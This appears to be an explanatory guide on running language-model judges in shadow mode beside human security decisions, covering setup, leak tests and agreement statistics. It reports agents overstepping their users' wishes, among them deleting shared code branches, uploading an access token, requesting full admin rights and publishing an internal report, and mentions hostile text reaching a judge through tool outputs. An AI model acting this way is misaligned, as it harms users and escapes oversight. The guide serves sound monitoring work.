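# Running language-model judges in shadow mode for security decisions, and comparing them with human decisions

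## What a shadow judge does and which decisions it can follow

Companies have begun to let large language models make security decisions, such as whether an AI agent may run a command or whether an alert is a real attack. Before a company gives a model that authority, it can run the model in shadow mode. The existing controls stay in force while the company logs the model's verdicts without acting on them, and someone later compares the log with what people decided.

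In one example, a coding agent (a program in which a language model writes and runs code for a developer) tries to save a report to the company's internal drive. The upload fails, so the agent asks permission to publish the file on a public code-sharing site instead. The developer, busy with something else, clicks approve, and the report goes onto the open internet. Meanwhile, a second model, the shadow judge, has received the same request together with the company's data policy and has written "deny" to a log that the developer never sees.

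The click and the hidden log are invented, but the agent's fallback is real. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes the company's coding agent, Claude Code, doing the same thing during work at Anthropic. In that case, the second model had the power to refuse and used it.

That second model is an LLM judge, a large language model that gets a case and a written policy and returns a verdict, such as approve, deny or escalate (hand the case to a person). *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026) writes the general form as a function, $R = P_\theta(X, C)$, where $X$ is the thing to assess, $C$ is the context (instructions, criteria and perhaps worked examples), $\theta$ is the model's parameters and $R$ is the result. In the upload case, $X$ is the request and $C$ contains the data policy. Changing the policy text or the model therefore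 makes a different judge, even if the product keeps its name.

What the "deny" does depends on the mode in which the judge runs.

In **shadow mode**, the judge's verdict doesn't change the outcome, and the people deciding don't see it. The report still leaks, but the company has a record that the judge disagreed with their decision.

In **advisory mode**, the developer sees the verdict before deciding. Seeing "deny" might have made him reread the request, or he might have approved it anyway, perhaps because of information the judge didn't have. Either way, his decision is no longer independent of the judge's, so the company learns less from comparing the two.

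**Enforcement** means that the verdict takes effect without a person confirming it, so here the upload does not happen. OpenAI's *Auto-review* documents a judge with this authority in the coding agent Codex. When the judge denies an action, the agent receives the judge's reasons and an instruction to find a materially safer path or stop and ask the user. The user can overrule a particular denial for one retry, which the judge also reviews.

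### Two kinds of error, and who was right

The developer approved and the judge denied, and the company can't tell from the log which decision was right. To find out, it needs a reference verdict, which is the best available answer to what the decision should have been. A reference verdict can come from expert review, a known outcome, or a test case deliberately built to be harmful. The human decision, by contrast, is what the person responsible decided in the ordinary course of work, whether or not it was right.

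People sometimes approve requests they have not read, or have read but not understood. By Anthropic's count, users accept 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. But people may also have relevant information that is not in the request. For example, if the developer knew that the company had cleared the report for publication last week, his approval was correct and the judge's denial was the mistake.

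*AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) gives each alert a true label, $y$, and a separate label from the analyst, $\hat{y}$, whose accuracy may drop as a shift goes on. Research on LLM judges often separates the two less strictly. Al Masoud and colleagues note that benchmarks commonly treat human preferences as the gold standard. That is defensible when the question is which of two summaries reads better, but much harder to defend when the question is whether a file leaked, because that has a factual answer.

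In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) ran their judge on a sample of requests from March 2026 that OpenAI's own users had approved, and the judge approved 99.1% of them. This is decent evidence that the judge would seldom block requests that users would approve. It doesn't show whether the users should have approved those requests, and a judge that approved everything would have scored 100%. The team therefore measured safety on separate, synthetic cases that the judge should deny.

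Once reference verdicts exist, two rates describe a judge's mistakes. The miss rate is the share of harmful cases it lets through. The false-block rate is the share of harmless cases it denies or escalates. Suppose 1,000 requests include 10 harmful ones. A judge that approves 2 of the 10 has a miss rate of 20%, and if it also stops 5 of the 990 harmless requests, its false-block rate is about 0.5%. Both rates can be calculated for people in the same way. For example, the developer's click counts as a miss if the report was confidential.

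Lowering the false-block rate usually raises the miss rate, and vice versa. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a judge with two stages. The judge first runs a quick check, instructed to lean towards blocking, on every action it receives, then runs a slower check on only the actions the first one flagged. The second stage can release actions but never add a block, so false blocks can only fall and misses can only rise. On 10,000 real actions by agents working for Anthropic's employees, the false-block rate fell from 8.5% to 0.4%. On 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, the miss rate rose from 6.6% to 17%. Anthropic was testing its own product, and the 17% figure is rough because it represents only about nine cases. Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on how serious each kind of error is, which varies considerably between kinds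 of decision.

### Permission requests from AI agents

Today the person who started a coding agent usually decides whether to approve its requests. Coding agents often work inside a sandbox, a restricted area where they can read files and run commands without asking. They request approval when an action reaches the sandbox's boundary. OpenAI lists commands that need wider permissions, blocked network connections, edits to files outside the permitted folders, certain calls to connected applications, and visits to new websites. In an illustrative snapshot of internal use from Trębacz and colleagues, 720 of 10,000 actions reached that boundary. A judge shadowing the approval prompt would have ruled on only those 720.

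The person sees the proposed command and roughly remembers what they asked the agent to do. A judge works from a record, and designers disagree about how much that record should include. OpenAI's judge receives the user's messages, the agent's visible updates, and relevant tool calls with their outputs, and it can also run read-only checks. Anthropic removes the agent's prose and the tool outputs, so the agent's arguments cannot lead the judge to a bad approval, and hostile text in a web page or file cannot reach the judge through tool outputs. This also removes some useful context. If an agent tries to delete a job whose number the user never mentioned, the judge cannot tell whether the agent looked the number up or made it up. Some disagreements between judge and human will come from such gaps in evidence and have little to do with judgement.

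When a judge misses a harmful action, the damage can be permanent. Anthropic's incident log includes an agent that misread an instruction and deleted branches of code on a shared server, one that uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and one that attempted to change the structure of a live database. A false block usually does less harm, because the agent can reconsider and often finds another way. Trębacz and colleagues report that this works after more than half of denials at OpenAI. The rest can go to a person, but no one may be available when an agent runs unattended. Anthropic explains that Claude Code in that setting ends the process after three denials in a row or twenty in total, so a few false blocks close together can lose a night's work.

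### Security alerts

Larger organisations run a security operations centre, a team that watches the alerts from tools monitoring networks and computers. Junior analysts make the first decision, which is to close an alert as harmless or pass it on for investigation. They have the alert, its severity score, related events from a central log system, and whatever they know about the organisation. That knowledge matters because a login at 3 a.m. may be an intruder or a colleague who always works at that hour. A judge in shadow mode would receive the same alert and return its own verdict. Here, "letting a case through" means closing a real attack as harmless, and a "false block" means passing a harmless alert on for investigation.

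Missing an attack gives the intruder more time inside the network. Ndichu and colleagues cite IBM's 2024 estimate that the average breach costs $4.88 million. Each false alarm takes up a few minutes of an analyst's time, and there are a great many of them. In one large centre that the survey cites, only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to a real attack. At that rate, about ten of every 100,000 alerts are real, and a judge with a false-block rate of 1% would escalate roughly a thousand harmless alerts alongside them. Overloaded analysts suppress whole classes of alerts or skim by severity, so too many false alarms eventually lead to missed attacks as well.

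In alert triage, some alerts also never get a human decision, which is rare for permission prompts. Ndichu and colleagues define an "uninvestigated rate" for these alerts. A judge can rule on all of them, but the log has no human decision to compare with its verdicts. If the trial treats a missing decision as a verdict of "harmless", it records decisions that the analysts never made.

Practitioners are wary of handing this work over to language models. In *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 people from 17 organisations who worked in such centres and had used the models. Most valued them for repetitive work such as writing reports, but a majority rejected them for core decisions such as detection and incident analysis. Their concern had shifted from the false alarms that dominate conventional work in these centres to the real attacks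 that colleagues might overlook by relying on a model. These are opinions, some from early 2025 and so about much weaker models, and they are little evidence of how often a current judge errs. The fear of over-reliance is still a reason to consider shadow mode, in which analysts never see the model's verdicts and so cannot rely on them.

### Access requests

An employee, a contractor or a piece of software asks for rights, such as access to a shared folder or customer database, or an administrator's role in a cloud account. A manager, the system's owner or an administrator typically decides, based on a form that names the role and gives a reason, plus some knowledge of the requester's job. The approver may know why a colleague needs billing data but have little idea what the requested role permits.

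A judge can check whether a request asks for more access than the task needs. Anthropic gives an example from its own operations, in which someone asked an agent to set up read-only access to billing and the agent requested a cloud role with full administrative control of the account. The judge caught the mismatch. A person filling in a form can make the same mistake.

Wrongly granted access may do no harm for years, until somebody steals the account or its owner misuses it. Such mistakes are therefore hard to notice, and the outcome will rarely be known in time to serve as a reference verdict. A wrongful refusal causes trouble the same day, when someone cannot do their job and complains or, worse, borrows a colleague's login. An approver who hears about every refusal but almost no bad approvals has good reason to approve requests, so the human decisions in the log will lean towards approval.

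### Where the method comes from

Software engineers have long tested new versions of a service on copies of real traffic. Istio, a system that routes traffic between the parts of a large application, calls this mirroring or shadowing. It sends the new version a copy of live requests, outside the path that users depend on, and ignores the responses ("fire-and-forget"). *Dark Launching* (2020), an entry on Martin Fowler's website, describes a similar practice of running new back-end behaviour for existing users without their being able to tell, mainly to measure load and performance. A shadow judge uses the same kind of infrastructure, but its purpose is to produce responses that the company keeps.

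The closer precedent for a shadow judge is the silent trial in medicine, where a model makes predictions about current patients and the clinicians treating them do not see the results. McCradden, London and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, in context*, list "shadow trial" and "shadow evaluation" among the other names for a silent trial.

*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) shows why shadow mode is useful. The study's model read ultrasound images of infants' swollen kidneys and predicted which had an obstruction that would need surgery. On held-out images from the original data, it reached an AUROC of 0.90. (AUROC is the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is no better than chance.) From August to December 2020, a separate research team recorded the model's predictions on new patients while the clinical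 team treated the children as usual, without seeing the predictions. On these 523 kidneys, the AUROC was 0.50. The model had flagged every kidney as obstructed, so it missed no obstructions but had a false-alarm rate of 100%, as would a security judge that denied every request.

The new patients were younger, and more of the obstructed kidneys were on the right side, so the researchers first gave the model age and side as extra inputs. That barely helped. The main problem was the image format. The original files were JPEGs and the new ones were PNGs, and saving the new images as JPEGs brought the AUROC back to about 0.85. After retraining, the model scored above 0.9 in a second silent trial.

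The blinding also protected the reference verdict. The study counted a child as "obstructed" if the medical record showed that the child eventually needed an operation. If surgeons had seen the predictions, they might have operated partly because of them.

A replay, which runs a model over stored past cases, can miss such faults. *DEPLOYR*, which describes a framework for running models inside hospital record systems, identifies another problem with replays. Researchers sometimes select past cases using information that nobody could have had at the moment of prediction. The same mistake can occur with stored security alerts if the file already includes the analyst's closing notes.

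Medicine has no settled method for silent trials, though. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* (Tikhomirov et al., 2026) screened 891 articles from 2015 to 2025, included 75, and found no formal guidelines for health settings and wide variation in what the studies reported. Nearly all the studies reported technical measures such as AUROC or precision, but far fewer checked the model's outputs against what turned out to be true of the patients in the clinic.

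### Why organisations try it

The first motive is that approval prompts tire people, who then loosen the controls. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of OpenAI's internal users had let their agent run any command that begins with the word "python", which permits nearly anything. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of Claude Code's active command-line users had written a standing rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt, and that a quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts switched off. Both companies sell the judge that would replace the prompts, so they have an interest in reaching this conclusion, but these figures are counts of settings, not estimates of how carefully people read the prompts. In security operations centres, the pressure comes from having more alerts than analysts can examine.

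Neither motive requires a shadow phase, and some products already let the judge decide. The reason to start in shadow is that published results come from someone else's traffic. Trębacz and colleagues warn that their own ratios depend on the use case, the environment and the sandbox setup. A bank whose agents handle payment systems has a different mix of requests and a different policy, and it may well have its own equivalent of the JPEG problem, such as a log format that truncates long commands before the judge reads them.

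## Setting up the judge so that it cannot change outcomes

The shadow judge in the upload example has to receive the agent's request at about the same time as the developer does, rule on it, and write "deny" to a log without the agent or the developer noticing. This takes some care because most tools that can run such a judge are designed to block actions.

### Copying the case and freezing the evidence

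The natural time to copy a case is when it reaches the person who decides, because each copied case can then be compared with a human decision. A security alert reaches that point when it enters the analyst's queue, and an access request does when someone submits the form. With coding agents, there are several possible points. Anthropic's toolkit for building agents supports hooks, pieces of the developer's own code that run when a certain event occurs. Anthropic describes one that runs before every tool call, meaning any single action such as running a command or editing a file. A judge attached there would mostly rule on actions that no person considers, because most actions stay inside the sandbox. A separate hook on the permission request is better for comparing the judge with human decisions.

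Hooks can also miss cases. For example, a hook that watches the file-writing and file-editing tools doesn't run when the agent writes a file with a shell command. The simplest check is to compare the number of human decisions each day with the number of copied cases in the log.

The team has to store the evidence as it stood when the person decided. If the agent asked to run `python build.py`, the team has to store the script as well as the command, because the script may have changed an hour later. *Guarded Commits* (Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues, 2026) points out that a log entry reading "Alice approved" doesn't identify which version of the work she approved, or under which policy. The paper's design stores the evidence under a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the content changes. It also records the reviewer, the policy version, the times, and the version of the software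 that displayed the evidence.

This was tested on 271,035 records of past decisions from code review, translation and writing assistance. The recomputed hash matched the stored one in all 252,386 records that included the finished work, so the storage works. The test did not check whether a record reproduces what the reviewer's screen looked like. A snapshot also cannot recover evidence from outside it, such as a message from a colleague.

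Default logging may not capture enough. Niemi, writing on the search company Elastic's website, notes that Claude Code's usage records leave out prompts and tool arguments unless an administrator chooses to include them. With the defaults, a team would know that the developer approved an action but not which one.

The judge may need less evidence than the log contains. *ScopeJudge* (2026), which studies judges for agents that carry out security tests, compares several inputs. The cheapest is the policy and the proposed action alone, and the most expensive is the agent's full transcript. In one intermediate option, a second copy of the model first summarises each tool output. Whichever input the team picks, the log should keep the exact text that the judge received.

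### Writing the policy and calling the judge

The policy should state what happens after each verdict. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) gives a good example in its prompt for a judge of security alerts. A verdict of "false positive" closes the alert, perhaps with no further human review, while "true positive" sends it to an analyst. The judge may close an alert only if the evidence supports a harmless explanation for the activity, or if the alert itself contains no sign of attack tools, reconnaissance or odd behaviour. Finding no related events elsewhere is not enough. The prompt also ties confidence to evidence, with 0.5 to 0.7 for a likely verdict on thin evidence, and requires the judge to leave the verdict empty until it has decided.

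The policy should describe these consequences even in shadow mode. The judge might decide differently if told that its verdicts don't count, and the company wants to learn how the judge would decide if the company later put it in charge.

The judge should be called outside the decision path. By default, an agent built with Anthropic's toolkit waits for a hook to return, so a shadow hook should only put a copy of the case on a queue and return an empty answer, so that the normal permission process still applies. A separate program takes cases from the queue, calls the judge, and writes the verdicts where neither the agent nor the reviewers can read them. The judge can then take ten seconds or run overnight without delaying the agent. *AgentTrustCI* (2026), which covers testing for agents written in Java, also proposes running a judge as a separate stage alongside the existing fixed checks,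 but it doesn't build or test one.

A judge that runs inside a background hook can lose verdicts. Anthropic warns that Claude Code kills any background hook still running when a non-interactive session ends. The lost verdicts would come disproportionately from the last actions of a session and from cases that took the judge longest, so the remaining verdicts would not be a fair sample. Running the judge in a fully detached process avoids this, although a background hook looks simpler.

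The last step is to join each verdict to the human decision, using an identifier that both records share, such as the tool call's ID. This step must also exclude apparent human decisions that no person made. In Anthropic's usage records, each "accept" or "reject" has a source, which may be the user, a configuration setting or a hook. When a setting accepts a request, nobody has looked at it. If an analyst never opened an alert, the human-decision field stays empty. If a reviewer edited a command before approving it, the approval applies to the edited version, so the judge has to rule on that version too before anyone compares its verdict with the approval.

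### An example log record

The following record for the upload case is invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Case identifier | `req-20418`, also the ID of the tool call |
| Copied at | 5 October 2026, 14:02:11.3 |
| Evidence snapshot | Full command, the developer's messages, the report file; hash `9f3c…` |
| Shown to the developer | Permission dialog version 4.2; command cut off after 80 characters |
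| Shown to the judge | Full command, the developer's messages, the data policy |
| Policy version | Data policy for agents, version 7 |
| Model version | Model name with release date, prompt hash `41ab…`, sampling settings |
| Verdict | Deny |
| Reason | "Publishes an internal report on a page that anyone can open." |
| Confidence | 0.9 |
| Abstained | No |
| Call status | Completed |
| Latency and cost | 3.1 seconds; 4,200 tokens |
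| Human decision | Approve; source: user |
| Human decision time | 14:02:13.2 |
| Reference verdict | Empty until someone reviews the case |

The row for what the developer saw can change how a reviewer interprets the whole record. Suppose the command ended with an option that made the page public, but the dialog cut that option off. The developer approved what looked like a private upload. A reviewer who later read only the full command would call the approval careless and conclude that the judge is better than people at spotting leaks. But the judge was given more of the command than the developer was, and the easiest fix is to widen the dialog box.

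The times show that the developer answered after 1.9 seconds, before the judge had finished, so the verdict can't have influenced him. He probably didn't read much of the request in that time.

"Abstained" and "call status" need separate fields because a judge that declines to rule is different from a call that fails. LiteLLM's *LLM-as-a-Judge* documentation covers a judge built into a gateway between applications and language models. If the judge's reply is missing or unreadable, the gateway still returns the response being judged to the caller and records that the judge failed to respond. An analyst who counts everything the gateway let through as an approval will mistake an outage for a very lenient judge.

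### How a shadow judge leaks into outcomes

The delay a judge adds is easy to overlook. *Information-Dense Reasoning for Efficient and Auditable Security Alert Triage* (2025) puts the delay from existing language-model approaches at three to five seconds per alert. Newer models may be faster, but a judge that hangs is worse than a slow one. If a hook that runs before a tool call never returns, Claude Code waits 600 seconds by default and then blocks the call. A team can test for this by delaying the judge by a minute or so and checking that requests reach people and actions run as quickly as they do with the judge off.

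A judge can also slow user traffic from outside the request path. LiteLLM counts judge calls towards the limits of whichever model deployment serves them. If judge calls keep failing, the gateway may temporarily stop sending requests to that deployment, even though users' requests also depend on it. The judge should have its own deployment, and the team should make the judge fail repeatedly in a test environment while watching for effects on ordinary traffic.

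A judge in shadow mode can still block requests if the software treats a missing verdict as a refusal. Anthropic's Cowork product does this deliberately, denying an action if the permission check can't run. That is sensible when the judge is guarding something, but in a shadow trial every outage would block requests. LiteLLM has a parallel mode that can be mistaken for shadowing. It runs the judge alongside the main model, but the gateway discards the main model's answer if the judge rejects the request. Only the "log" setting lets everything through, and the default is "block".

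The most useful test is to replace the judge with a dummy that always denies, and check that the dummy blocks no actions. The team should then try a dummy that always approves, because approvals can also affect outcomes. In Anthropic's toolkit, a hook that returns "allow" can approve an action without prompting the user, so a badly wired shadow judge could remove the human decision it was meant to observe. With the approving dummy, people should get exactly as many prompts as before. The team should also test dummies that return garbage, return nothing, and crash.

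The verdict can also leak to the reviewer, or to the agent, which might then change its plan. Anthropic's background hooks can't block anything, but certain text fields in their output reach the agent on its next turn, so putting the judge's reason in one of those fields could influence the agent. A simple test is to put a unique nonsense word in every reason during a trial run and search for it in the agent's transcripts, the reviewers' screens, the ticketing system and the chat channels.

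Finally, the judge may be able to act. Command hooks in Claude Code run with the user's full permissions, so a judge started from one may have access to the same files and passwords as the developer. Even a read-only tool can have effects. For example, if a judge of security alerts visits a suspicious address, the attacker may notice. The judge should run under its own account with only the credentials needed to call the model. To test this, the team can instruct the judge to write a file, send a message and open a web page, and confirm that the operating system or network blocks each attempt. A refusal by the model does not count as a pass, because the model might comply with a different prompt.

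The team should repeat these tests after software updates, since the behaviour they check can change. Older versions of Claude Code reported a hook timeout to the agent as a rejection by the user, which made unattended sessions stop and wait. During the trial, the team can also leave the judge off for a random tenth of sessions and compare their approval rates, decision times and completed tasks with those of the rest. Detecting a small leak this way would take many sessions, but the comparison can catch leaks that nobody thought to test for.

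### A design without an allow field

*Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) builds the separation into the format of the judge's output. Agent libOS is a runtime, a layer of software that runs agents and carries out their operations. An operation goes ahead only if deterministic code confirms that several conditions hold, including that the operation is within the agent's permissions, task limits and resource budget, and that a fixed policy or a person has approved it.

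An optional component called Semantic Shadow, off by default, adds a classifier that assesses some approval requests and incoming data. In shadow mode, it records what would have happened if the component had influenced the outcome, but it can't change the real outcome. The classifier can return only findings from a fixed list, along with its confidence, whether the case is unfamiliar, and whether it abstained. Its output has no general field for "allow" or "deny", so if a programmer connected it to the wrong part of the system by mistake, that part would receive no approval to act on. Zhang also describes a later stage in which the component has a little real authority, but deterministic code still decides what to admit.

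This is a stronger safeguard than a setting that someone can change. It makes comparison with human decisions slightly harder, because a finding such as "possible leak of internal data" is not yet a verdict. A team that used this format would need a fixed rule for turning findings into approve or deny, and would also have to log the rule's version.

Zhang tested the boundaries of the shadow component, Semantic Shadow, in a suite of 33 scripted tasks that also covered a dozen or so other parts, such as file access and Git. The full system passed all 33, with no unauthorised effects and no false denials among 119 recorded effects. Zhang gives no separate result for Semantic Shadow, and the tests that remove one protection at a time never remove it. The paper also has no figures for the classifier's accuracy or its agreement with people. The results, reported by the system's own developer, are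 some evidence that the boundary holds in scripted cases, but no evidence that the classifier's findings are any good.

### Live shadowing and replay

A team can also run the judge over stored cases, which is much quicker than waiting for new ones. *CrabTrap* (Franceschi, 2026) describes a tool from the financial company Brex that supports this. The tool is a proxy, a program that all of an agent's web requests must pass through. It first applies static rules, which take microseconds and allow or deny a request based on its address and type. If no rule matches, an LLM judge reads the request and a written policy and returns "allow" or "deny" with a reason. CrabTrap enforces these verdicts, so this is not a shadow deployment.

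As an agent's common requests become clear, the team writes static rules for them, and in one production use the judge ruled on fewer than 3% of requests. This keeps cost and delay low, but it also limits the judge's record to unusual requests. If an agent leaks data through an address that a static rule allows, the judge never reviews the request. A shadow judge could rule on a sample of the requests that the rules allow, which would show whether any of the rules are too broad.

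CrabTrap stores past requests and can replay thousands of them against a draft policy in minutes to show which decisions would change. But the stored decisions come from CrabTrap's own rules and judge, so agreement with them shows only that the new policy behaves like the old one, which may have been wrong.

CrabTrap can draft a policy from an agent's past traffic. Brex compared such policies with human judgement, and Franceschi reports that policies drafted from a few days of traffic matched it on "the vast majority" of held-out requests, meaning requests not used in the drafting. He doesn't give the exact share, the number of requests, or how many of them a person would have denied. If that last number was small, a policy that allowed nearly everything might have matched just as well. Policies drafted this way can also permit an agent's bad habits, because those habits are part of its traffic.

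Replay is more reliable for fixed rules than for language models. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) tested a deterministic checker on 2,975 tool calls, once after the fact and once as if the calls were happening live, and got the same decision on every call. *AgentTrustCI* notes that an LLM judge can still give different answers even when the model version is fixed and the settings are chosen to reduce randomness. A team should therefore replay the old policy twice before testing a new one. If 2% of verdicts flip between those two runs, a 2% change under the new policy may be due to randomness alone.

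Evaluators also have to choose how much of the past to re-run. Bindschaedler and colleagues distinguish four modes, from displaying the stored record to re-running everything against live systems. For a judge, the sensible mode is to re-run the model but supply the stored results of any lookups. If the judge queries a live threat database instead, the result may flag an address as malicious when nobody knew that at the time of the original decision.

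In their own experiment, the researchers simulated rules that skip human review and compared the results with the reviewers' recorded decisions. In code review, reusing earlier decisions and automatically approving documentation changes skipped 8.5% of reviews, and the results differed from the recorded decision in about 0.1% of all cases. In translation, adding one rule for supposedly low-risk text doubled disagreement from 5.3% to 10.6%. The replay log recorded which rule had applied to each case, so the researchers could trace the increase to that rule, whose decisions differed from the reviewers' in roughly 63% of the reviews it skipped. They stress that these disagreements are not necessarily errors.

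Replay can't reveal problems in the live connection, such as the change of image format that ruined the kidney model, and it can't measure delay or lost verdicts. It is best for developing the policy. Once the wording has settled, the team should stop changing it and start live shadowing on new cases, because a policy adjusted to fit last month's log will perform better on that log than on new cases.

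### Shadowing every case or a sample

Every shadowed case requires at least one extra model call, which is more expensive if the judge gets a long transcript. Permission prompts are often few enough to shadow them all. A centre with 100,000 alerts a day may prefer to shadow a sample, but sampling leaves out most of the cases that matter. If ten of each day's alerts are real attacks, a 1% random sample will include about one attack every ten days.

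A reasonable compromise is to shadow all cases of the most dangerous kinds, such as requests for administrator rights, and a random sample of the rest. The log should record each case's chance of selection so that the team can weight the results later. The team has to select cases before the person decides, for example by a calculation on the case identifier. Otherwise, the team may pick cases that turned out to be interesting, and the resulting rates won't represent the cases as a whole.

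Privacy is also a reason to shadow fewer cases. Commands and alerts can contain passwords, customer data and employees' names, and the trial makes a second copy of them and may send it to an outside company. Niemi notes that Claude Code's usage records already include the user's email address. A log that also records how many seconds each person spent on each decision could easily become a tool for monitoring staff, so the trial should replace names with codes. The trial can limit exposure by keeping the sensitive analysis on the company's own machines, as *Information-Dense Reasoning for Efficient and Auditable Security Alert Triage* does, and using cloud services only for light work. It can also mask secrets before the judge sees them. Masking should leave a label such as "access token", because a judge that sees only a blank can't tell that the agent was about to publish a token.

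Deleting evidence quickly protects people but makes the log less useful. Zhang's runtime lets an operator reduce stored content in steps, from the full text to a summary and then to a hash, while keeping the record of what happened. The team can use a hash to prove that a document is the one somebody reviewed, but not to review or replay the case. It therefore has to keep the full evidence at least until it has drawn its audit sample (the logged cases it will review again) and obtained reference verdicts for those cases. After that, it can reduce most cases to a summary or a hash and keep the full text of the audit sample for longer under tighter access.

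## Measuring agreement between the judge and human decisions

Once the log pairs each of the judge's verdicts with a human decision, the comparison starts with four counts. The invented log below covers 10,000 permission requests, of which people approved 97%.

| | Judge approves | Judge denies | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Human approves** | 9,600 ($a$) | 100 ($b$) | 9,700 |
| **Human denies** | 100 ($c$) | 200 ($d$) | 300 |
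| **Total** | 9,700 | 300 | 10,000 ($n$) |

The developer's upload would be one of the 100 requests that the human approved and the judge denied.

The judge and the human gave the same verdict on 9,800 requests, so the agreement rate is 98%. This is only one percentage point higher than the score of a judge that approved everything, which would match all 9,700 human approvals. For this reason, hamel.dev's *Using LLM-as-a-Judge For Evaluation*, a practitioner's guide, advises against using raw agreement when one verdict is much more common than the other. The guide reports agreement of over 90% for a judge of machine-written data queries, but about half the cases in that test were failures, so a judge that always gave the same verdict would have scored around 50%.

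Cohen's kappa subtracts the agreement that would arise by chance. If judge and human each denied 3% of requests without looking at them, they would both approve 0.97 × 0.97 = 94.09% and both deny 0.03 × 0.03 = 0.09%. Their chance agreement, $p_e$, is therefore 94.18%. With observed agreement $p_o$ of 98%,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.98 - 0.9418}{1 - 0.9418} \approx 0.66$$

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, which is what the judge that approves everything gets.

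Recall and precision show the direction of the disagreements, which a kappa of 0.66 does not. The judge denied 200 of the 300 requests that people denied, a recall of 67%. If the company had put this judge in charge, it would have let through the 100 other requests that people stopped. People denied 200 of the 300 requests that the judge denied, a precision of 67%. The remaining 100 are either needless interruptions or dangers that people missed. hamel.dev recommends reporting recall and precision separately. These terms fit best when the comparison is with correct answers. Human decisions are often wrong, so a 67% match with human denials does not mean that the judge's miss rate is 33%.

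McNemar's test looks only at the disagreements and asks whether the two kinds are equally common:

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b - c)^2}{b + c} = \frac{(100 - 100)^2}{200} = 0$$

The test checks whether the judge and human are equally likely to deny a request. If they are, a value above 3.84 would arise less than 5% of the time. Here the test finds no difference because each denies 3% of requests, even though they disagree on 200 cases. It can show that a judge is stricter or more lenient than people, but two deciders who never denied the same request could also score 0 if they denied equally often.

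Most of these measures also change with how common denials are, even if the judge behaves exactly as before. The last column shows the measures when people deny only 30 of 10,000 requests and the judge still denies two thirds of those and about 1% of the requests people approve.

| Measure | Formula | The log above | A judge that approves everything | Same judge, rarer denials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
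| Agreement rate | $(a+d)/n$ | 98% | 97% | 98.9% |
| Cohen's kappa | $(p_o-p_e)/(1-p_e)$ | 0.66 | 0 | 0.26 |
| Human denials the judge also denies | $d/(c+d)$ | 67% | 0% | 67% |
| Judge denials the human also made | $d/(b+d)$ | 67% | No denials | 16% |
| McNemar's statistic | $(b-c)^2/(b+c)$ | 0 | 300 | 77 |

Agreement goes up and kappa falls by more than half, though the judge is no better or worse at recognising what people would deny. A team therefore can't compare its kappa with one from another company, or even from another month, unless the denial rates are similar. Publishing the four counts is safer, because anyone can calculate the other measures from them.

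Readers can also use the counts to see how much evidence there is. The 95% confidence interval for the judge's 67% is about 61% to 72% with 300 human denials, but 49% to 81% with 30, regardless of how many approvals the log contains.

### CrowdStrike's 98%

The best-known agreement figure comes from CrowdStrike, a security vendor. In February 2025 it released Charlotte AI Detection Triage, which classifies alerts from customers' computers as true or false positives, assigns each a priority and recommends an action. CrowdStrike (2025) reported that the tool agreed more than 98% of the time with the triage decisions of Falcon Complete, the company's own team of analysts who handle alerts for customers.

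The announcement omits the number of alerts and the share that were real attacks. It also leaves unclear whether "agreement" covers only the true-or-false verdict or the priority and recommended action as well. The missing share of real attacks matters most, because the published figure is compatible with very different detection rates. Suppose the analysts called a share $\pi$ of the test alerts real, and the tool disagreed with them on 2% of all alerts. In the worst case, every disagreement was a real attack that the tool called harmless, so the tool matched at least $1 - 0.02/\pi$ of the analysts' real attacks. That minimum is 96% if half the alerts were real and 80% if a tenth were. If only 2% were real, a tool that called every alert harmless would still reach 98% agreement.

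It is also unclear whether CrowdStrike kept the test cases separate from the training cases. The company trained the tool on millions of triage decisions, which its press release describes as "years of curated Falcon Complete triage decisions", so the tool learned from the same team it was compared with. That is a sensible way to build it, but a fair test needs alerts that arrived after training ended. According to Security Boulevard's *CrowdStrike Charlotte AI Detection Triage Aims to Boost SOC Efficiency* (2025), the tool keeps learning from triage decisions, so the test would also need a fixed cut-off date.

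In August 2026, CrowdStrike's product page still gave the figure without the missing details. CrowdStrike now calls it "over 98% accuracy" against the Falcon Complete team's decisions, a stronger word for the same comparison. A new comparison might be harder to interpret because CrowdStrike (2025) has since announced a version of Falcon Complete that works with Charlotte AI, so the analysts' decisions may no longer be independent of the tool's. A buyer should ask for the four counts on alerts later than the training data, using decisions by analysts who had not seen the tool's verdicts.

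### Escalations, abstentions and confidence

Many judges can also escalate, which adds a column to the table. Kappa still works, with $p_o$ as the share of cases on the diagonal and $p_e$ calculated from the row and column totals. But the developer at a permission prompt usually has no "escalate" button, so an escalation can never match the human decision. Whoever runs the comparison has to decide how to count escalations, preferably before seeing the results.

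Counting escalations as denials is reasonable for measuring interruptions, but it loses information. Suppose that 120 of the judge's 300 "denials" in the log were escalations, 40 on requests that people denied and 80 on requests they approved. People then agreed with 160 of the 180 outright denials, or 89%, but denied only a third of the escalated requests. This judge is fairly good at choosing which decisions to leave to someone else, which can't be seen in the two-by-two table. If the judge and the people both have a middle option, weighted kappa can give partial credit, for example by counting an approval against an escalation as half a disagreement.

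Finer scales are often no more informative than pass or fail. hamel.dev argues for pass or fail over scores from 1 to 5, because different people mean different things by a 3. A security decision eventually becomes a yes or a no, so a team that collects scores will still have to choose a cut-off.

A judge that is allowed to abstain can raise its agreement rate by avoiding difficult cases. If the judge had abstained on 100 of the 200 disputed requests, agreement on the rest would have risen from 98% to 99%. That may be what the company wants, if a person handles the abstentions. The team should report the share of cases the judge ruled on alongside its agreement rate for those cases, and check whether it abstained mainly on requests that people denied.

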